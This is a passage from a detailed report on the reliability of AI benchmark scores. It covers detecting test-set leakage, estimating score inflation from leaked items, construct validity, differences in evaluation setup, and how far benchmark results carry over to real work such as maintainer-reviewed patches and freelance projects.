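For the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and e = 0.5, the formula gives 2.486 / (0.5 × 14.07), or about 35%, so roughly 70 questions would have to leak before the test became reliable. If 20 questions had leaked, the test would detect the leak less than one time in five. Detecting an exposed fraction of 10% with the same detector takes about 2,470 questions.

| Items tested | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
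|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 71% | 35% | 18% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 2,500 (Humanity's Last Exam) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 14,000 (MMLU) | 8% | 4% | 2% |

To halve the smallest fraction of leaked items that a test can detect, an auditor needs either four times as many items or a detector with twice the separation. Most benchmarks have a fixed size, so the auditor usually needs a better detector.

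The separation also depends on what leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 reading questions, with four copies of each. Exact copies produced a separation of about 1.0, paraphrases 0.7, and questions with their words shuffled 0.4. Training on the answers alone produced no measurable separation. The model was tiny and the paraphrase group had only 138 questions, so these numbers won't carry over directly to large models. But they show that a detector that works for exact copies can miss leaked answers entirely.

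### What the formula assumes

The formula requires seen and unseen control items that match the benchmark. It also assumes that training on some items doesn't change the scores of the others. The CoDeC experiments with MMLU give reason to doubt this. Items must also be independent, so ten paraphrases of one question count as one item.

It also assumes that the auditor knows exactly how the model scores on unseen items. In practice the auditor has to estimate this from a limited number of items, which adds noise. With 198 suspect questions and 198 unseen ones, the effective sample size is only 99, and the detectable fraction for e = 0.5 rises from 35% to 50%.

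Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula fails at small sample sizes. They trained models on a random half of a text collection and used the other half as unseen controls. Nine of 12 such experiments passed their main validity checks. For an exposed fraction of 20%, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, which should have provided 80% power. The actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. The test typically needed about 1.7 times as many items as the formula calculated. Simulating the whole test on the control data gave better sample sizes, with 79% to 92% power in eight of the nine experiments. In the ninth, the simulation correctly produced no recommended sample size.

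These failures occurred with strong detectors and very few items. In the experiment with exact copies of reading questions, the formula gave a required sample of 208 to 371 items, and the test reached 80% power with fewer than 256 to 512. The 35% limit for GPQA Diamond is therefore probably about right, but if it is wrong, the true limit is probably higher.

An outside auditor usually can't measure e for a closed model, because nobody outside the company knows which items the model has seen. The auditor can then only show how the detectable fraction changes with e, as in the table above.

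Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the exposed fraction that needs fewer assumptions. The bound never rose above zero in their audits. Certifying an exposed fraction of 10% to 20% would require roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group, which is more than almost any benchmark has.

### What "no leakage found" has to include

According to Shihab and colleagues, a negative result means something only if it comes with the detector's separation, the number of items, and the outcome of the validity checks. Combined with the failures above, this suggests that a report should state:

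- the exact model and benchmark portion, and what access the auditor had
- where the unseen items came from, and whether a classifier that reads only the text can tell them from the suspect items
- the detector's separation, and how the auditor measured it
- the number of independent items in each group
- the false-alarm rate and the smallest exposed fraction that the test would probably have detected
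- which kinds of leakage the test covers, such as exact copies, paraphrases or answers alone
- whether the test detects known leakage in a similar model after the same kinds of later training.

Braun built a test that looks for leakage in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. The test detected no leakage in models that researchers had deliberately trained on test items. One result had looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in a correction that the test uses. Without these models known to have leakage, someone might have taken the test's other negative results as evidence that there was no leakage.

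A careful conclusion for GPQA Diamond might then read: "With a separation of 0.5 and a well-established score for unseen questions, this test would probably have detected exact copies of 35% or more of the questions. It can't rule out smaller leaks, paraphrases or leaked answers."

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that disclosure of the training data is still the most reliable basis for claims about leakage, with statistical tests as supporting evidence. Disclosure doesn't prevent leaks, but it let outsiders prove that the Soofi S data contained GPQA questions. A statistical test would at best have given them grounds for suspicion. A company that keeps its data private can search it and publish the results, but Oren and colleagues warn that such searches can contain bugs or cover only selected benchmarks, and that everyone else has to trust the company.

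Benchmark developers can also make the tests stronger. Oren and colleagues ask them to randomly shuffle their questions before release and to say so, which would make the ordering test valid. Braun notes that most benchmarks have no comparable set of unseen questions. Developers could create one by withholding a random part of their questions, but it would have to be large. With 1,000 published questions, 1,000 withheld ones and a separation of 0.5, the smallest detectable fraction would still be about 22%.

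## Estimating how much leakage raises a score

Even when a model is known to have trained on test items, measuring how many points it gained requires knowing what it would have scored without them. Nobody can observe that score for a finished model, so researchers estimate the gain by writing new questions, comparing questions from different dates, or deliberately training models on test items.

### Exposure and inflation

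*Inflation* is the number of points that exposure to test items adds to a model's score. If α is again the exposed fraction and g is the average gain on an exposed item, then

inflation = α × g

For example, if 30% of the items leaked and the model gained 20 points on those, its score is six points too high. The formula assumes that seeing the leaked items doesn't help the model with the others.

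The gain g can be zero. The developers of Olmo 3 ran one stage of its training twice, with and without benchmark text in the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the leaked text substantially changed scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But the model scored close to 0 on LeetCode programming problems either way, and it already scored near the maximum on an easier multiple-choice version of SQuAD without the leaked text. Some of the change on DROP may not be inflation, because the filter that removed benchmark text also removed DROP's training portion, which developers are free to use.

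Exposure can also lower a score. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models trained with and without added test items, some of which were common-sense questions in multiple-choice form. The more copies of these questions a model's training data contained, the worse the model did when the same questions were presented as sentences to complete.

### A new test that matches the old one

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared GSM8K with 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. People wrote these without help from any language model. The team matched the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

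- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets. Such old models probably solve few problems in either set, so this is the weakest check.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text also tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. Still, most of the models' ability carried over to the new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved over half of them.

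Later work on GSM8K suggests that GSM8K and GSM1k didn't match perfectly. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 9% of the GSM8K problems they sampled, whereas the GSM1k team had discarded every problem on which a second solver disagreed with the writer. Faulty problems would lower scores only on GSM8K, which would hide some inflation. This may be one reason several Claude models scored higher on GSM1k.

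### What a six-point gap can show

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly on an old test (80%) and 370 of 500 on a new one (74%). The standard error of the gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.8 to 11.2 points. Chance alone probably didn't produce the gap, but its true size could be under one point or over eleven. To narrow the margin to two points either way, each test would need about 3,400 questions.

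This interval accounts only for luck in which questions each test happens to contain. It doesn't account for a systematic difference in difficulty. Suppose that nothing leaked, and that the model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 375 | 125 | 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% |
| New test | 300 | 200 | 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 50% = 74% |

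Replacing 75 easy questions with hard ones is enough to produce the whole gap. If the new test were easier instead, the gap would understate the inflation.

A second model that can't have seen the old test helps separate the effect of leakage from that of difficulty. If it scores 62% on the old test and 58% on the new one, difficulty seems to explain four of the six points, which leaves two for leakage. But this estimate combines the errors of four scores. Its standard error could be as high as four points, so the estimate is compatible with no inflation.

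### Questions from before and after the cutoff

A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 dated problems from programming contests, so anyone can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its cutoff. GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff in autumn 2023, and a DeepSeek model's score dropped sharply on problems published from September 2023. Jain and colleagues think both models had probably trained on the older problems.

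A rise in difficulty could also lower scores on the newer problems, but the share labelled "hard" across the whole benchmark rose only from 22% before September 2023 to 25% afterwards. That change is too small to explain a steep drop, although such labels are rough. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of operating-system crashes, similarly compares the parts of the system affected and the size of the developers' fixes before and after the cutoff.

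Models can score higher on older questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes all came after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because their knowledge was less out of date for those questions. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone can't distinguish leakage from such effects, however many questions are added.

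They look instead for a sudden drop at the cutoff. Performance without memorisation should change gradually, while the benefit of memorised answers should end at the cutoff. As a baseline they use models with no cutoff near that date, since a change in problem difficulty should affect those models too. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 9.0 points at its cutoff relative to the baseline, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5. Neither model had a significant drop at the five other dates tested. This is much better evidence of inflation than a before-and-after gap, but it applies only to problems published near the cutoff.

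Researchers have to choose the baseline carefully. When Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the much stronger GPT-5, the estimated leakage rose, because a weak model benefits less from recent knowledge.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, criticise cutoff comparisons on other grounds. They had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, and the drop in scores after the cutoff disappeared. They also generated 1,643 questions from maths and physics papers with known dates. On these, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher after their cutoffs. But when the task was to fill in gaps in the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by one to five points.

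These results show that a model can have been trained on the source without any drop appearing, so the absence of a drop isn't evidence that a test is free of leakage. They don't show that the original drop on LiveCodeBench was spurious. The drop disappeared when the problems were rewritten, and memorization of the original wording explains this better than a difference in difficulty does. If the newer problems had simply been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting, unless the rewriting changed their difficulty.

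### Adding known amounts of test data

Training experiments avoid the problem of matching questions, because the researchers decide which items leak. They can compare a model's score on leaked items with its score on randomly withheld ones, or with the score of an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the leaked items.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch with multiple-choice questions mixed into the data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used MATH, which requires a model to write out a solution. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, gave existing models extra training on newly invented tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues gave existing models reworded versions of problems from MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles.

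| Experiment | Parameters in the model | Copies of each leaked item | Gain on leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 4 | 5.9 points |
| | 1.6 billion | 4 | 15.6 points |
| | 1.6 billion | 12 | 30.3 points |
| | 1.6 billion | 144 | 43.3 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | up to 10 | little or none |
| | 34 to 344 million | about 100 | from near zero to near the maximum |
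| Singh | 7 and 31 billion | 32 in each of two formats | 3.2 to 10.7 points |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | 4 reworded versions, seen ten times | 13.2 to 16.9 points |

More copies of a test in the training data raise scores more, but the gain per copy varies. A multiple-choice test requires only a slight preference for the right option, so four copies already help. To reproduce a written solution, a model has to continue it correctly for dozens or hundreds of words. In the MATH experiment, a single copy made the reference solutions measurably more predictable to the model, but even ten copies barely changed the score.

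The MATH gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and mostly vanished when they sampled the models' outputs more randomly. But these tiny models could solve almost no MATH problems without memorising them. A large model might be able to adapt a memorised solution to a reworded problem.

The LeakScale gains did survive rewording almost unchanged. Each of LeakScale's 2,048 tasks has a unique key and four possible values, and nothing in the task reveals which value belongs to the key. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Models scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they hadn't seen, as expected from guessing. The model that gained most scored 35.7% on tasks whose answers it had seen. Renaming the fields or tables left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

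This result seems to conflict with the MATH result because the two experiments made different demands on memory. In LeakScale the key stays the same in every version, so a model only has to recall one association. This design shows clearly that exposure caused the gain, but it is less useful for predicting inflation on an ordinary test, where a model can work out many answers without having seen them. Singh also says the results describe deliberate training after the main stage, not the scattered copies in web data.

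### Gains on questions the model never saw

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR into two halves of 125 problems and trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of one half. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on that half and to 87% on the unseen half. Training on reworded copies raised accuracy equally. Olmo 3's score on a separate detective-story test didn't change, but it was close to chance, so the test could hardly have detected a broader improvement.

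The effect of leakage varies by benchmark. Training on exact copies of half the Python exercises in MBPP raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by only 2 points on the other. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, training on reworded copies barely helped, and one set made the model worse.

In another experiment, the team tried to imitate a realistic leak. They estimated that each MBPP problem has about four duplicates per 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples, so they put four reworded versions of each MuSR problem from one half into a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than versions trained without the duplicates. The setup was not very realistic, since duplicates of this one benchmark made up 5% of the data. Part of Olmo 3's gain also came from the version trained without duplicates getting worse, falling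 from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Matched tests like GSM1k can miss part of the gain from leakage. If training on leaked questions makes a model better at the whole style of question, its score on new questions in that style rises too, and the gap between the tests measures only the extra advantage on the leaked questions. Whether the shared gain is inflation depends on what the score is supposed to represent. A gain on MuSR-style puzzles, for example, is a real improvement at those puzzles but may not be an improvement in reasoning.

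### Leakage that fades and returns

Models forget leaked questions as they train on new text. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 144 copies of some questions early in its training. After enough training on new text, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. In OLMo-7B, training on four copies of four benchmarks raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared during the first 13% of the remaining training, leaving about two points.

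The advantage disappeared completely only when training continued on new text. When the small model was trained repeatedly on the same data, some of the advantage remained. Questions spread evenly through the training also left a larger advantage than questions concentrated near the beginning or the end. Copies of a popular benchmark on many websites would probably be spread out evenly too.

Score inflation from leaked test items can fade during training and later return. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items near the start of 25 billion tokens of extra training. By the end, models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters had lost nearly all of their advantage over otherwise identical models trained without the test items. After both versions received further training on clean practice problems, the gap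 widened to more than two points in almost every case, with a maximum of four. An audit before this final training could therefore miss inflation in the version that people use.

The gain also depended on the kind of final training. After training on worked examples, it appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, the models with the leak also did somewhat better on related tests that hadn't leaked, so part of their advantage was probably real. The differences are only a few points, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) notes that even Hubble's paired models sometimes disagree on items that neither was trained on.

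### Why models score lower on SWE-Bench Pro

In the second half of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was at least 74.9%. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng and Da (2025) tested coding models on the newer benchmark of that name, and all of them scored below 45%. One possible explanation for the gap is that models had memorised many of the Verified fixes and lost that advantage on the new tasks. When OpenAI questioned models, it drew out complete fixes for Verified tasks but none for SWE-Bench Pro, which gives this explanation some support.

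The 30-point gap could also arise because the new tasks are harder, as Deng and Da intended. Many would take a professional hours or days and require changes to several files, while Verified contains many quick fixes. The broken tasks that OpenAI later found in SWE-Bench Pro probably lower scores too. Any mixture of these causes could explain the gap.

Splitting Verified at the models' cutoffs wouldn't resolve this, because there are too few newer tasks to compare. *BenchChecker* (2026) points out that most of Verified's fixes date from before 2023 and that nearly all leading models have cutoffs in 2024 or later. A model old enough not to have seen the fixes would be a poor baseline, because models from 2023 could resolve hardly any SWE-bench tasks.

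A better comparison would use new tasks with fixes of similar size and difficulty. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compares models' scores on tasks from March and April 2025 with their scores on Verified and on tasks from January 2025. Neither set of new tasks can have leaked into the training data of a model trained before January, so any gap between its scores on the two sets must come from differences between the tasks or from chance. If that gap is ten points, a ten-point drop from Verified to new tasks is weak evidence of memorisation.

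## What a benchmark must show about the ability it claims to measure

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made from AIME questions could have correct answer keys, a fair grader and no leakage, but Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A score reported as "mathematical ability" would therefore cover only part of that ability.

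A benchmark's items have to represent the ability in its name, and claims about a model shouldn't go further than the items do.

### How 445 benchmarks define and sample an ability

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts and kept 522. Then 29 experts in machine learning and language processing read the papers closest to their own fields and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

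For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the sorting.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Experts dispute the definition (share of those with one) | 47.8% |
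| Some artificial tasks | 40.7% |
| Only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Only convenience samples | 12.3% |
| Convenience samples along with other items | 27.0% |
| Error margins or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

"Harmlessness" is a disputed concept because researchers use the word for different things. An artificial task might ask what the characters in an invented conversation believe. A convenience sample consists of items that were easy to get, such as questions from an existing dataset.

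Some of these figures are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers and agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined the ability it tested, which is barely better than chance for a yes-or-no question. They agreed even less on how realistic the tasks were and how the creators had sampled them. The 47.8% is also uncertain and is probably best read as "about half", because the appendix counts 225 disputed definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would make it 53%.

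The reviewers agreed much more on whether a paper's claims matched its definition, and in 435 of 453 assessments the claims did. This is more reassuring than the rest of the review, though claims can easily match a vague definition. Other people may also overstate the results later, when they quote the scores.

Few benchmarks are compared with real use. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of benchmarks include a comparison with a more realistic setting, but most of these are benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. The appendix counts only 23 actual comparisons.

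### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

The review ends with eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues apply to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The middle column below gives one possible way to test each recommendation.

| Recommendation | A concrete test | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Ask two experts to sort 50 items by whether the definition covers them, and see how often they agree | Its creators define it clearly, but don't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
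| Measure only that ability | Compare scores with and without the required answer format | Arithmetic slips can cost points, since the benchmark has no built-in calculator |
| Use a representative set of items | List the kinds of problem the ability includes and count the items of each kind | The problems are varied and people checked them, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Run the same models on the old and new versions and explain any differences | Not applicable, because the problems were new |
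| Prepare for leakage | Withhold a random part of the items and compare scores on the two parts | It has no canary string and no withheld items |
| Use statistics to compare models | Check whether the confidence interval for the gap between two models includes zero | Its creators report several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Read 50 failures and count how many show a lack of the named ability | Its creators didn't do this, but other researchers did later |
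| Justify the benchmark's validity | Name a real use that the score should predict, and explain why these tasks and this scoring fit it | Its creators compare it with older maths sets, but don't explain how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. They don't expect every benchmark to follow every recommendation, but they want creators to explain any they skip.

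### Five kinds of evidence

Psychologists have long had to give evidence that a questionnaire measures something they can't observe directly, such as a personality trait. Anyone arguing that a benchmark is valid needs similar evidence.

A benchmark's items should cover the important parts of the ability. Bug fixes alone, for example, can't show that a model can design a new program. Models that do well should also do well on other tests of the same ability. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 35.2% include this comparison.

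The score shouldn't depend much on unrelated skills. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model can lose points for a misplaced bracket. To separate formatting from the ability being tested, an evaluator can check whether the model can produce the format on trivial questions, or let it try again when only the format was wrong.

A valid score should also predict performance outside the test and stay stable when the test is repeated. Suppose one model always passes the same 400 of 500 tasks, while another has an 80% chance of passing each task. Both score about 80%. But if a task counts only when the model passes it five times in a row, the first model still scores 80% and the second scores about 33%. This difference matters a great deal when nobody checks the work afterwards.

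### Separating ability from model size

Agreement between two tests can be misleading. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so even tests of unrelated skills will rank models similarly.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes tasks such as recognising sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size.

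Kearns then built a statistical model with two layers:

ability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

score = weighted sum of abilities + error

Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model. *w* is the effect of size on an ability, and the remainder accounts for differences in ability between models of the same size. The weights reflect how much each set of questions depends on each ability. The error covers peculiarities of a single set, such as odd wording. Kearns also transforms the scores so that they rise along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing.

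Ordinary factor analysis, an older method that psychologists use to find the abilities behind test scores, allows for error but does not account for model size. Another older method, observational scaling laws, extracts abilities from the scores without allowing for error in any single test.

With ordinary factor analysis, one general ability explained 72% of the variation that the question sets had in common. Kearns considers this ability mostly a stand-in for the AI model's size. With the new statistical model, three main abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with reasoning and common sense, and with keeping track of many steps.

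However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three abilities, so the curve seems to explain the change better than including size does. All three abilities still correlate with size.

The new model's predictions were somewhat better than the scaling-law method's. Kearns withheld one set of questions at a time, fitted each method to the lower-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for the scaling-law method and 3.56 for size alone. But the difference between the first two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single set of questions accounts for about 70% of it. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the three "abilities" could partly reflect skill with that format.

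### One model, two setups

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goal a model has to work out for itself. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to results from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

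The two setups give the model different kinds of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Here are the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the previous version:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
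|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, more reasoning effort raised the score by 24 points. On the adapted setup it made almost no difference.

OpenAI had already argued for the adapted settings in July, when they tripled the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is good if the question is what the model can do with its normal memory. For comparing models from different companies, the standard setup has the advantage of giving them all the same kind of memory. It would be unfair to compare one model's adapted score with another's standard score.

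Safety evaluators should probably care more about the higher score, since users can turn on the adapted settings too.

The effects of a setup are not always this easy to measure. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checks eight cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure in the evaluation process. The researchers recorded whether each failure occurred and, separately, how much it changed the scores. Sometimes they couldn't measure the change because they couldn't reconstruct the original configuration or access the relevant setting.

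### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A patch passes SWE-bench Verified if the tests pass, but a software project's maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the benchmark.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for 95 tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

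The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, and standards change. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

On average across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged about 21%, a gap of 34.9 points. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, which narrows the gap to roughly 25 points (METR's exact figure is 24.2).

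This adjustment assumes that the maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. It also depends on only 47 human patches, and METR's error margin doesn't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the gap is real, but it could be as small as 18 points or as large as 30, rather than 24.2.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others because they broke something else in the project or didn't fix the issue, so taste alone doesn't explain the gap. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models, but the models had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model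 in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result doesn't justify subtracting 24 points from a current model's score.

### Real work, graded by hand

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

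In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the newer models. Epoch graded the work by hand. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings.

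Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Their creators tend to set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark.

This is good evidence that the models couldn't yet replace Epoch's staff. It's weaker evidence about other workplaces, because the tasks were few and all came from one employer, who also set the standard.

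### From 80% of coding tasks to an engineer's job

Suppose a company announces that its model passes 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a newspaper reports that the model can do a software engineer's job. Inferring the second claim from the first takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed for this step |
|---|---|
| The model passed 80% of these tasks | The exact model and setup, the number of attempts, and records of the runs |
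| It really solved about 80% of them | An audit of both passes and failures, and a search for leaked fixes |
| It would solve about 80% of similar issues | New tasks, drawn at random from a clearly described set of projects, with an error margin |
| Maintainers would accept its fixes | Blind reviews that include human patches, with a chance to respond to comments |
| It can fix bugs in most software | Tasks in other programming languages, in large private codebases, and with vague bug reports |
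| It can do a software engineer's job | A list of what engineers in that job do, and a trial of the whole job that counts supervision, cost and serious mistakes |

SWE-bench Verified supports the first claim if the company publishes its setup. The second is already doubtful because of faulty tests and leaked fixes.

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a usual error margin of about 3.5 points either way, but that margin applies only to tasks like the ones in the benchmark. Its tasks all come from 12 Python projects, and they probably underrepresent bugs that are hard to test, because every fix had to come with tests.

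METR's study addresses the fourth claim. The models it tested would have fallen well short of their benchmark scores, at least without feedback.

The last step is the largest, because engineers also decide what to build, ask customers what they meant and review each other's code, and SWE-bench tests none of this. A trial could go better than expected from the benchmark score, since a model in a real job can ask questions and correct its mistakes, or much worse, if the model needs so much supervision that it saves no time.

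The closest evidence about whole jobs comes from freelance work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and web apps. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index was first released. Most of the listed fields aren't software engineering, and the rate is rising quickly, so the 15.8% is weak evidence of how a current model would do as an engineer.

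### When an imperfect benchmark can still rank models

One reply is that most people only want to know which model is better, and a flawed benchmark can still show this. METR similarly says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

The reply is often right. With *p* again for the share of tasks that a model really completes, and *a* and *b* for the rates of false passes and false fails, rearranging the earlier formula gives

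score = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are the same for two models and add up to less than 1, the model with the higher *p* also has the higher expected score, though the errors shrink the gap between the models.

The models' order can change if the errors affect them differently. Suppose model A completes 70% of the tasks and model B 65%, and the grader never accepts a wrong response. If it rejects 20% of A's correct solutions, because A tends to use different function names, and only 5% of B's, then A scores 56% and B about 62%. Leakage that benefits only one model can also change the order.

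METR's study suggests how this could happen with real models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse. A one-task lead is too small to be meaningful, and the test scores alone would also have hidden a difference that matters to maintainers.

The ranking also has to be for the right ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone choosing a coding model by the overall index would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

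A benchmark can rank models fairly well if they were tested with the same setup, if grading errors and leakage affect them about equally, if the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce, and if models that score higher also tend to do better at the intended use. These conditions are easiest to meet when one model is far ahead. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is safe to release or good enough to work alone.

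### Validity audits can have hidden faults

One way to audit a benchmark's validity is to edit its items. Changing the format of a question shouldn't affect a model's score much, while an edit that reverses the correct answer should. Auditors can summarise the results as a ratio:

effect of meaningful edits / effect of surface edits

A high ratio of the score change from meaningful edits to the score change from surface edits suggests that the model responds to the content of the question. But a bug that stops the surface edits from reaching the model can also produce a high ratio. If meaningful edits change the score by 0.20 and surface edits change it by 0.10, the ratio is 2. With the bug, the measured effect of the surface edits is zero. If the denominator has a minimum of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio rises to 20, and the bug makes the benchmark look excellent.

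Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found a bug like this in their own work. They were auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models, and on two of the benchmarks, edits to the answer labels never reached the model. They also found several other faults that a reader couldn't have noticed from the published numbers:

- One model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The software had counted the more stereotyped sentence in each pair as correct, so the model had actually preferred the stereotype almost every time.
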